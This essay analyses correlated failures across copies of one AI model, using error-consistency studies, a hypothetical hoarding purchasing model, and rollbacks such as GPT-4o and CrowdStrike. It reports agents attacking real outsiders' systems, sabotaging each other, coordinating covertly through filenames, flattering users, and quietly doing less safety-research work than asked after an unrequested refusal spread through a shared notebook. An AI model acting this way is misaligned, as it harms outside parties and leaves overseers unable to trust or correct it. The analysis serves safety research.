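where I is the error-incoherence and p is the average failure rate over all the checks. If a model fails 20% of checks and half of its error is random, ρ is 0.375. If 70% of its error is random, ρ is still 0.125. To bring ρ down to 0.01, the random share would have to be 79.2%, when the highest possible value is 80%. A model whose errors look mostly random can therefore still produce highly correlated failures when many copies face the same problem. When they work on unrelated problems, the correlation is much lower, so the danger depends on how many of them a change in the world puts in the same position.

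Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held even within a single task. When the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length, randomness accounted for a much larger share of the error in the longer half, although accuracy was similar. In one extreme example, Sonnet 4 changed its answer to a question about being disconnected almost every time it was sampled. Copies should therefore fail in more varied ways on long tasks than on short ones, which is somewhat reassuring because companies increasingly give agents long tasks.

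Another of their experiments shows that averaging repeated answers does not reduce a shared error. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias did not change. Averaging answers from 32 copies would therefore remove about 97% of the variance but none of the bias.

The effect of model size is less clear. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that consistency stayed the same or rose with size in most of the experiments, and that the paper's abstract emphasises the exceptions. Hägele and colleagues called the relationship inconsistent in a February 2026 summary.

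Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found a clearer trend on short factual questions. For each question, they took a model's most probable answer, drew 15 more at random, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, the number of inconsistent errors fell markedly as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer errors in total, but a larger share of them were errors that nearly every copy would make.

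The two studies are compatible, because Hägele and colleagues also found more consistent errors in larger models on easy questions. A common way to catch errors is to compare several answers from one model and treat disagreement as a sign of error. Tan and colleagues found that on self-consistent errors, this method did about as well as guessing, and sometimes worse. Most of these errors were specific to one model, so a different model could help catch them.

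### What the Hot Mess result leaves open

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, correlated goal misgeneralization is less likely. But they tested models on tasks with clear right answers, where they believe the training objective was sound. They worry that if developers specify the objective badly, bias would dominate as models become more capable and their other errors shrink.

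Their tests also did not look for distinguishing situations. A purchasing model tested on thousands of ordinary orders would make a few scattered mistakes and score as highly incoherent. The hoarding would appear only in a shortage, when nearly every copy would hoard. Similarly, copies of a model with the option-A habit that Mishra and colleagues studied would mostly make the same mistakes, but only once the right answer was no longer always A.

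According to the critique, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, but that is no reason to infer that it would not pursue goals against people's interests. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers behind the study, replied that having such a model would be a much better position to be in, and that measured relationships between kinds of error are a better guide to very capable systems than thought experiments.

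For copies of one model, the reply is correct on the tasks tested, because two copies would almost never fail on the same one. It is less reassuring about tasks outside the test. Even a squared bias of one in a million is consistent with every copy failing on one task in a million, and that task might be deciding what to order when a port closes.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a plausible explanation unrelated to the models would fit the same results, which would leave the study's broader conclusion unproven. One of the researchers replied to the first critique, agreeing that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. This is a poor measure of whether a model has a stable goal, but it determines whether copies make the same mistake.

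### The same mistake in separate runs

In 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents from its own cybersecurity tests, which are messier but more realistic than exam questions. In the tests, Claude models had to break into a fictional organisation's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open, and they attacked real systems belonging to outsiders. The incidents involved seven runs by four models.

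Four of the seven runs used Claude Opus 4.7 on the same test. In all four, the model mistook the same real company for part of the exercise. The company's name was nearly identical to that of the fictional target. Anthropic found no coordination between the runs, but they may not have been completely independent, because the model came across user accounts in the company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left.

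Seven runs that came to light because they went wrong cannot show how often copies fail together, but Anthropic's replays can help estimate it. Its staff restarted a model many times from a chosen point in a run and tallied what it did next. In one run, an internal research model had tested whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. When staff replayed that stretch of reasoning, the model reached the same wrong conclusion in 75% of replays. If two copies in that position reasoned independently, both would be wrong in about 56% of cases.

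The model knew enough to do better. When separate instances saw each piece of evidence without the history of the task, they took 66% of the pieces as signs of a real system, while the model in the original run had read only 31% that way. The gap was larger for Claude Mythos 5, the model in the incident that worried Anthropic most, at 79% against about 1%. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the models read evidence in ways that justified going on with the task. A slant that recurs from run to run also produces bias in the separate, statistical sense.

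The mistake therefore depended on the context as well as the weights, and in some cases a small change to the context removed it. When staff gave the research model an explicit way to abandon a broken task without penalty, it abandoned the task in every replay that began when its original target went down. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified replays. A notice in the company's system that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. Different prompts can thus protect some copies from a fault they all share. But copies that do similar work under similar instructions are likely to build up similar contexts, and then the fault appears in many of them.

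Correlation also matters within a single run. The research model eventually recognised a real company and stopped its attack, but when Anthropic replayed ten further actions from that point, the model backed off in 5.5% of cases. If every stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, about 6% of runs would still be going after 500 actions. If the same misjudgement persisted through every stretch, a run could continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

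The incidents show that a flawed disposition can recur in separate runs without communication between them. They are not a clear example of goal misgeneralization, because Anthropic could not find a single root cause in training and it is unclear what the models had learned in place of the intended behaviour. The failures appear to have been largely non-deceptive, since the models did not try to conceal what they had done or evade oversight. However, measurements of Mythos 5's internal activity weakly suggested that it was sometimes less certain than its written reasoning implied.

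### Does fine-tuning break the similarity?

Many businesses fine-tune a model for their own work, so their copies no longer have identical weights. Hubinger argued in 2020 that advanced AI systems would be similar, and he expected fine-tuning to make little difference. He reasoned that training an advanced model would cost far more than running it, so most organisations would buy or adapt an existing one, and competitors would imitate whatever had already worked. He concluded that the systems would probably all have about the same degree of alignment, meaning the extent to which they pursue the intended goals.

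A critic in the comments accepted that the systems would share their algorithms but expected their fine-tuning data to differ widely. Because alignment depends heavily on fine-tuning, the critic argued, similar algorithms do not imply similar goals. The critic's example was GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that businesses were then adapting to different tasks. The critic still expected most systems to end up similarly well aligned, but attributed this to people's efforts to align them. The critic also suggested that anyone who calls AI systems similar should say in what respect.

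Hubinger replied that fine-tuning matters only until a model is general enough to do all the tasks people want. After that, a prompt or some fine-tuning merely tells it which task to do. He did not expect this step to change whether the model is really trying to do the tasks it receives or has some other objective. Asked whether this applied to GPT-3, he said that he had in mind a system that pursues an objective of its own fairly coherently, and that he was quite uncertain. The critic doubted that models would become such systems. The two also disagreed about whether warning signs would come before a disaster.

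Later experiments give Hubinger some support. Brown and Young's agents kept their early preferences through later training, and retraining only partly removed the option-A habit. There is also reason to expect this when a hospital fine-tunes the purchasing model on its own orders from years of plentiful supply. Those orders contain no distinguishing situations, so the hoarding rule scores perfectly again and the training does nothing to correct it.

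The critic can point to the wide gains that Jagadeesh and colleagues got from changing a small part of a model's training data, which suggest that a modest amount of training can shift dispositions broadly. Fine-tuning can also change, by chance, which errors a model makes. Hägele and colleagues cite work by Bui, Savova and Wang in which models with identical accuracy disagreed on up to 70% of individual answers when only the random starting conditions of fine-tuning differed. Two firms that fine-tune the same model on the same data might therefore end up with models that make different mistakes, although all the copies within each firm would still make the same ones.

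Anthropic's incidents are mixed evidence. The four Claude models were trained differently and went wrong in related but different ways. Mythos 5 and the research model treated the real internet as a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission. An early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, but it mistook outsiders' machines for part of the exercise.

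Newer models did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while its successor Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment training to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning. But a customer who fine-tunes a model to process invoices, unlike a developer doing alignment training, is not trying to improve the model's conduct and may not know that the fault exists.

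The variance formula helps show how much fine-tuning would have to reduce the correlation between copies. Suppose the million copies are split evenly among 100 fine-tuned versions, and ρ is 0.01 within each version. If the versions fail independently, the standard deviation falls from about 3,160 to about 318. If fine-tuning only halves the correlation between copies of different versions, to 0.005, the standard deviation is still about 2,250. For any given copy, 99% of the other copies belong to a different version, so the correlation between versions accounts for nearly all of the variance.

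Fine-tuning would therefore have to remove almost all of the shared tendency. This is unlikely for a fault that comes from the original model, given the evidence that early habits partly survive later training. The critic's argument is stronger for faults that arise during fine-tuning, since those may affect only one customer. None of these experiments directly measured the correlation between versions. To do so, researchers would have to fine-tune one model for many jobs and then expose every version to the same distribution shift.

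## How one change can reach every copy at once

A flaw shared by every copy of a model does no harm until the copies meet situations that bring it out. If those situations arise on different days in different places, people can deal with the failures one by one. The copies fail together only when they also share a trigger, which can be an event in the outside world, an update from the developer, a change that the copies themselves cause, or content that passes from one copy to another.

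### An outside event

A shortage, a blackout or a new law changes the conditions that copies work in without anyone changing the model. Some events take effect within seconds, like the blackout that stalled Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco. Others take weeks. For example, a firm may not notice a port closure until a supplier postpones a delivery. A change in the date may reach more copies than any other trigger. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a model that improved on tasks marked 2025 but underperformed on tasks marked 2026 and 2027. If a company deployed a model with that fault, every copy that had access to the date would get worse within about a day of New Year.

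Most events reach only some copies. A port closure doesn't affect a copy that drafts contracts, and a blackout affects only places on the same grid. The damage also depends on how much backup is available, such as spare stock or staff who can take over from the affected copies.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses a model called Claude Mythos Preview, accepts that testing cannot generally cover every situation a model may meet. It describes "proxy misalignment", a problem close to goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns bad behaviour from unbalanced training data even though each example looks harmless. Anthropic considers this less severe than some other kinds of misalignment because it sees no reason to expect the behaviour to be strategic or consistent across contexts. It worries most about a context that reliably brings out a rare bad action and also happens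 to make that action consequential, though it expects this combination to be rare. In the purchasing example, however, a shortage does both, because it makes the copies hoard just when hoarding does the most damage.

### An update

A developer can change the weights, the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) or the software that controls what a copy reads. Since many servers load the same files, such a change can reach every copy within hours. The surrounding software matters as much as the model. It includes the scaffold, which gives a model its tools and runs it through a task. When Anthropic considered which unseen faults might remain in Mythos Preview, its example was that heavy internal use of a new scaffold might bring out behaviour nobody had seen before.

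The usual protection is to release an update in stages. If a developer sends it to 1% of a million copies first, a fault affects at most 10,000 of them, and the developer can stop the release. This works for faults that appear in everyday use, like the flattery that came with the GPT-4o update. It would not catch a hoarding rule released in a year of plentiful supply, because the first 10,000 copies would order sensibly and the developer would send the update to the rest.

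### What happened to Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, records that Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

The timing suggests that an update was the cause. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed code that feeds Grok, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. In its apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed outdated code that was active for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to users' existing posts on X, including extremist ones. Business & Human Rights Resource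 Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* reports that xAI also blamed an "unintended action" for giving Grok instructions such as not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct".

The model's own contribution is less clear. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. But on 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He had also called Grok too compliant with users and blamed a "system prompt regression", according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*. Each explanation may be partly true, because a model that tends to match the tone of what it reads could behave acceptably until an update gives it worse text.

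Grok 4, a newer version, later used the same name. According to an xAI statement quoted by Willison, Grok 4 had no surname, so when asked for one it searched the web, found the viral "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as its answer. The first outbreak came from an update that exposed many conversations to the same fault at once, while this one came from one version's output becoming another's input. Neither is a demonstrated case of goal misgeneralization, because nobody has shown which goal, if any, Grok was pursuing.

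### A change the copies cause

Copies can also create the conditions that bring out their own flaw. In the purchasing example, with a target of 300 units and use of 10 a day, a copy facing a delivery time of L days wants

300 + 10L

units in stock or on order. Each extra day of delay makes it order another 10 units. A million copies respond to one extra day by ordering another 10 million units. Suppose that factories make exactly 10 million units a day, which is what the firms use. Once the warehouses are empty, those orders add another day to everyone's wait, and the copies respond to that day too.

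The size of this effect depends on how many firms use the model. Suppose buyers at the other firms order nothing extra, and the port closure lengthens all delivery times from 5 days to 20.

| Share of firms using the model | Extra units ordered at first | Eventual delivery time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 million | 20 days |
| 80% | 120 million | 30 days |
| 90% | 135 million | 55 days |
| 100% | 150 million | no limit |

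At 50%, the 100 million units in the warehouses cover the extra orders and nothing further happens. At 80%, the copies empty the warehouses and leave a backlog of 20 million units, which adds 2 days to deliveries. The copies respond by ordering 16 million more units, which adds another 1.6 days, and so on until the added delay totals 10 days. At 100%, each round adds as much delay as the one before, so the delay keeps growing.

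The copies' reaction can also spread the trigger to firms that the original event missed. Suppose every firm uses the model but the port closure delays deliveries to only 800,000 of them. The extra orders from these firms' copies still empty the warehouses and leave a backlog of 20 million units. Deliveries to the other 200,000 firms then also take 2 days longer, so their copies start to order extra.

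The speed of the process depends on how often buyers recalculate their orders. Four rounds would take a month if people reviewed orders weekly, but four hours if copies did so hourly. Even if nobody has found the flaw in the model, suppliers could slow the process by capping orders or stop it by keeping spare capacity.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar effect in real models. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests, about one in 20,500. Frequent requests are a good way to get one job through, but they block the queue when every agent makes them.

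In another experiment, Anthropic told three instances of the same model to rewrite one shared program, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. With every model Anthropic tested, the instances soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another instance's work. Each act of sabotage gave the others more reason to think they were under attack.

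This second experiment shows how the actions of similar agents can reinforce one another, but it isn't a clear example of non-deceptive failure, because Anthropic had given the agents incompatible instructions and some of them disguised what they were doing. The outcome also varied greatly between models. In 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5, the agents eventually agreed a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved at the end of the four hours.

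### Content that passes from copy to copy

Anthropic suggests that a shared forum, where agents can agree on rules, might prevent problems like the flooded queue. But a forum also lets one agent's mistake reach the others.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gives an example, which the commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) recounts in detail. Several Claude agents were looking for training data that seemed harmless to monitors but would make a model misaligned. They shared a notebook and sent their results to an automatic scoring system. One agent became uneasy about helping get data past safety monitoring. It accepted that the work was legitimate research, but decided to polish existing methods instead of looking for new ones. It wrote this decision in the notebook, and later agents did the same.

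The scores still looked normal. After three days, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found that the refusal had spread to several agents. Anthropic was concerned that agents had held back effort on safety research without anyone noticing right away, and that this behaviour had spread from one agent to another. It did not consider the incident a breach of its defences.

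Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), questions whether the agents' judgment was at fault. They had been told to invent ways of making models misaligned, and he thinks a model could reasonably hesitate to do that. He agrees that quietly doing less than the task required is a worry, but suspects the problem was more one of process than of alignment. His objection matters less for how behavior spreads, because the notebook could pass on either a sensible refusal or a harmful habit.

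A more serious problem is that some of the agents might have refused even without the notebook, since they were all Claude models with the same task. Researchers could test this by running the agents without a shared notebook. If they still refused, the notebook would have recorded a disposition they already shared rather than spread it.

A second case from summer 2026 raises the same difficulty. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents left messages for one another in the filenames of a compromised software store, according to Will Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026). They shared methods of attack, and one agent reasoned that it should carry on because its peers were doing so. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find these messages unless it was already looking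 for a way to cheat. The messages may therefore have done more to encourage agents that were already misbehaving than to corrupt well-behaved ones. The case also falls outside non-deceptive failure, because the agents coordinated secretly.

Anderson cites a 2026 study in which Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents is currently easy to prevent. He adds that this result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate ideas that would really spread. He also cites a study by Weckbecker and colleagues of spread through subliminal associations, which would be much harder to filter out because no readable message carries them.

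### Common cause and contagion

Anderson distinguishes spread between agents from spread through a shared environment, such as a codebase or popular website that many agents read. The first is contagion, in which each affected copy can affect others, and the second is a common cause. Either can leave thousands of copies misbehaving in the same way, but they develop differently and call for different defences.

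Contagion can be described by a number R, the average number of further copies that each affected copy affects. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out after reaching an average of

1/(1 − R)

copies, including the one it started with. That is 2 copies if R is 0.5, and 10 if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of copies to affect. Even then it takes time. If the number of affected copies doubles every hour, going from one to a million takes about 20 hours, and after 10 hours only about 1,000 are affected. A faulty update or a change of date can reach all million in a single step.

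Keeping copies apart helps prevent contagion. A company can restrict what they read from one another, start each task with an empty memory and look closely at the first odd case. Clearing a channel once may not be enough. OpenAI wiped the agents' original message board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set up another.

Keeping copies apart does not prevent failures that have a common cause. A million purchasing copies that have never communicated will all hoard when deliveries slow. The defences here are to train the model on the trigger, release updates in stages and limit what the copies can do to the system around them. A company that confuses this problem with copies influencing one another may waste the time it has. If the agents with the notebook would have refused anyway, deleting the notebook would have removed the evidence without preventing the refusals.

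### Do good dispositions last after release?

Developers usually test a model before release and assume the results indicate how it will behave afterwards. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that this assumption may soon fail. Redwood is mainly worried about models that come to work against their operators consistently, and it considers the spread of misalignment after release the most plausible way for this to happen in the near future.

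In this argument, a model with mostly good motives adopts a harmful goal on a few unusual inputs, perhaps a very ambitious task in the real world. Tests before release miss this because they contain few or no such inputs. The affected copy then spreads the goal to other copies. It might leave text in a shared codebase or on the internet, or break into the company's systems and change the instructions that other copies receive. A copy with an ambitious long-term goal has a reason to do this, since more copies with the same goal would help achieve it. Redwood thinks this could happen with less capable models than the usual story of deception requires, because the model would not have to fool its developers throughout training and testing.

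Most of this goes well beyond non-deceptive failure, but Redwood also notes that a copy may continue a pattern of behaviour it finds in its context without planning to spread anything. Redwood thinks the risk is still quite low, because today's models are not reliable or stealthy enough, but expects the risk to grow as models gain lasting memory and keep learning after release. It gives the MechaHitler episode as an example of spread after release. That description fits Grok 4's web search better than the original outbreak, which xAI blamed on an update.

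According to Redwood, only Anthropic has discussed this risk for a particular model, in section 5.5.3 of the Mythos Preview update. Anthropic argues that the channels between copies limit how far misalignment can spread. Copies inside the company communicate mainly by text, such as code and messages, and automatic monitors or employees see much of it. If a large piece of troubling information reached hundreds of copies over a few days, somebody would probably come across it. An early attempt to spread misalignment might also fail and reveal the problem. Anthropic accepts that copies might find unmonitored channels or communicate over the open internet. It also limits the argument to attacks that unfold over days and to damage that people can repair.

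Redwood largely agrees with this assessment for Mythos Preview. But it objects that the argument relies on the model being poor at long, stealthy plans, which may not remain true, and that Anthropic's overall conclusions don't account for the risk. The notebook episode supports both sides to some extent. The refusal was in plain text and a person found it within days, as Anthropic would have predicted. But that person was looking into slow progress, and the automatic scores had shown no sign of the problem.

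A common cause is a bigger gap in the argument, because there may be no message to intercept. When the port closes, each purchasing copy learns of the delay from its own supplier. Monitoring could still reveal what the copies do, and Anthropic makes a separate statistical argument that a misbehaving model would probably do so more than once. Suppose that a model has n good opportunities for a harmful act and takes each one independently with the same probability. The chance of exactly one attempt is highest when that probability is 1/n, and it is then

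(1 − 1/n)^(n − 1),

or about 37% when n is large. The model would otherwise make no attempt or at least two, and repeated attempts give monitors more to find. With a shared trigger, the attempts are no longer independent. There would probably be many of them, which makes detection likelier, but they might all happen before anyone had reviewed the first.

By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary of the August report, Anthropic still considers it highly unlikely that a model would start to misbehave in deployment if it hadn't shown similar behaviour in training. That claim supports its case against misalignment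 that appears across a wide range of inputs, but Anthropic is less sure about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Redwood's argument starts from this second kind, which includes goal misgeneralization. Anderson finds the report's assessments of present risk broadly reasonable but thinks it underestimates very widespread correlated failures.

### Why copies may not all fail together

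Even copies that meet the same trigger do not always respond in the same way. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time to build a game, 18 of them gave their working version of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". That is a lot of agreement, given that they could have chosen any name, but the other 12 chose something else. The chance that two agents picked at random both used the popular name was about 35%.

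Harmful actions can be much less consistent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026 with several models. Ten runs (about 8%) led to action against real targets on the internet, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This figure combines different models, so it is not the rate for copies of any one model. It does show that a situation that can trigger a failure does not always do so.

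Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and not all will be Claude models. But it still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. In one experiment, agents played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do badly if everyone does. Although the agents could talk to one another, they settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time.

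Differences in timing may offer more protection than differences in behaviour. A port closure would not reach every purchasing copy on the same morning, because firms have different suppliers, delivery dates and routines. Suppose all million firms use the model and news of the delay reaches them evenly over 15 days. The copies would order 10 million extra units a day, and the warehouses would run out on the tenth day instead of the first. If the news took 60 days to reach everyone, they would order 2.5 million extra units a day. Factories that could raise output by a quarter would keep up, and the warehouses would stay full even though every copy had hoarded.

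## Noticing a shared fault and rolling the model back

Extra time before a shortage is useful only if somebody repairs the fault in the meantime. Identical copies fail together because they load the same weights, but this also makes them easier to repair, since one new file can fix them all. If a thousand firms had each trained their own purchasing model and a hundred of those models hoarded, a hundred teams would have to find the flaw and retrain. With one shared model, a single team does the work once, and even firms that never noticed a problem get the repair.

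### Four steps and what they cost

A developer's response has four steps. The first is noticing that something is wrong with the model and not just with a few odd conversations. Next comes diagnosing, which means learning enough about the cause to know what would remove it. Somebody then has to decide to act, perhaps at the price of features that customers like. Finally, the company has to replace the model on every server that runs it. The copies go on doing harm until the last step is complete, so

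total harm ≈ h × (t_notice + t_diagnose + t_decide + t_replace),

where h is the harm per hour across all copies and each t is the length of a step in hours.

Suppose a million faulty copies each cause $2 of damage an hour, and the steps take 48, 12, 4 and 24 hours. Over 88 hours, the damage comes to $176 million. Making the 24-hour replacement instant would save only $48 million. The formula is approximate because h rarely stays constant. It rises if the copies make their own situation worse, as when the purchasing copies empty the warehouses, and falls if a stopgap removes part of the harm before the full repair.

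Having more copies need not increase the damage done before the developer notices a shared fault, because complaints also arrive faster. Suppose each faulty copy does $2 of damage an hour and draws one complaint every 10,000 hours, and the developer realises that the model is at fault after 500 complaints. A million copies produce 500 complaints in five hours and do $10 million of damage in that time. A thousand copies take 5,000 hours, or about seven months, and do the same damage. In the later steps, however, damage grows with the number of copies. If those steps take 40 hours in all, a thousand copies do $80,000 of damage during them and a million do $80 million.

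This calculation assumes that the complaints reach one place and that somebody counts them. A firm whose copy hoards stock might not complain, because it has plenty. Its suppliers would complain instead, but they might not know that their customers all use the same model.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI went through these steps in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

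In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's responses with several weighted reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the main reward signal had been limiting sycophancy, and that the new signal and other changes together weakened it, though each change had looked beneficial on its own.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have 10% of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.77 and the flattering one 0.63. If ratings have 40%, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. The flattering answer scores higher once ratings have more than a third of the weight, although neither signal has changed. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

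Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions. It also did well in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small number of users trying a new version with those of other users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off, and staff opened a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy.

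OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, so the doubters had only their impressions to weigh against good scores. The company released the update and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test gave little protection because, much like the new reward, it measured whether people liked the answers soon after reading them, and people often like flattery.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained right away. OpenAI monitored the reaction for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The episode lasted about five days, and OpenAI took longer to notice the fault than to replace the model.

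Most of the diagnosis came later. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company had already decided to roll back when teams met on the Monday to work out what had gone wrong. A major advantage of rollback is that a company needs to know only that the fault arrived with the latest update, and it can investigate the cause once the harm has stopped.

The cause was closer to a badly weighted reward than to pure goal misgeneralization, which Shah and colleagues define as requiring correct feedback in training. Here the feedback favoured agreeable answers, and the model learned to give them. The fault could appear without any change in the world, so users met it in ordinary conversations from the first day. The case is good evidence of how fast a company can replace a model, but it probably understates how long a misgeneralized goal could go unnoticed.

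### Faults that look like ordinary variation

Even a fault that affects everyday use can take weeks to identify. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude reported worse or inconsistent answers. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problem first looked like normal variation in performance but came from three separate bugs in the systems that run the models.

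Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but had trouble distinguishing them from ordinary feedback, and at first it could not reproduce the problems in its tests or its staff's own use. Three changes caused the problems, each affecting a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. Anthropic fixed one on 10 April. Another was an instruction to make the model less wordy, which Anthropic added on 16 April and removed four days later. Combined with other prompt changes, it had made the model's code worse.

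None of these was a flaw in a model's goals, but they suggest that a fault shared by all copies is in one respect easier to notice than a patchy one. If every copy gets worse on the same day, complaints rise sharply and point to a single cause, whereas three partial faults with different start dates produce a slow rise that resembles noise. A misgeneralized goal could produce either pattern. A sudden blackout would put many copies into distinguishing situations at once, while a shortage that reached firms over two months would look more like the Claude Code case.

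A developer could notice hoarding sooner by watching total orders across all copies as well as individual conversations. But someone would have to collect those figures, and firms may not want to share their orders with the developer.

### When an earlier version does not help

Rolling a model back fixes a flaw only if the earlier version lacks it. OpenAI described the GPT-4o version it restored as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was a March update, known as GG, that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had improved the model's maths, science and coding. It released a less validating default model, GPT-5, in August, more than three months after the rollback.

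The delay mattered because the harm to some users was serious. The journalists found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Other versions were in use during the period, and it is hard to know what would have happened without the chatbot. The cases therefore don't measure the harm done by GG or by the April update, but they show why a quick rollback is not a complete repair.

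Older versions are especially likely to share a flaw that arose early in training. If every version of the purchasing model learned from the same years of plentiful supply, each may hoard, leaving the developer with no safe version to restore. It must then train a new model or switch the old one off and leave firms without one. A fault can also return in a newer version, as the goblin habit did in GPT-5.5, which OpenAI began training before it found the cause.

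OpenAI could replace GPT-4o because the model ran on servers that OpenAI controlled. Developers that publish their weights for download can release a corrected version, but they cannot make anyone install it, and a firm that has fine-tuned the old weights would have to repeat that work on the new ones. These developers therefore largely lose the advantage of repairing every copy at once, and copies that aren't updated keep the shared flaw.

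Finally, replacing the model does not undo what its copies have already done. A supplier may have shipped the hoarded parts, and a hospital may have postponed operations because it lacked them. The four-step formula leaves out any such harm that continues after the model has been fully replaced.

### The CrowdStrike outage

A failure in ordinary software shows how slow a repair can be when it has to reach each machine separately. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, which sells security software that runs on its customers' computers, sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed Windows. According to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the file went live at 04:09 UTC and was withdrawn at 05:27, only 78 minutes later.

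Withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty update protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not restart those that had crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many of those devices belonged to organisations that run critical services.

Some machines recovered by themselves if they stayed online long enough after a restart to download the correction. Stanford University's *CrowdStrike Outage Affecting Windows Computers Worldwide* warned users that this might take 15 to 20 restarts. Somebody had to start the others in safe mode, a minimal version of Windows, and repair them by hand. Microsoft's *CrowdStrike issue impacting Windows endpoints causing an 0x50 or 0x7E error message* warns that this may require a recovery key. Microsoft also released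 a USB tool to automate part of the process. If every affected device had needed 15 minutes of a technician's time, the repairs would have taken about 2.1 million hours.

Delta Air Lines had to reset 40,000 servers by hand (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024), and its chief executive put the cost at half a billion dollars in five days. The airline cancelled more than 7,000 flights. Its operations were fully back to normal only on 25 July, four days after most other major carriers had nearly recovered (Fortune, 2024). Every customer received the same faulty file, so the difference in recovery time came from their own systems and their capacity to repair them.

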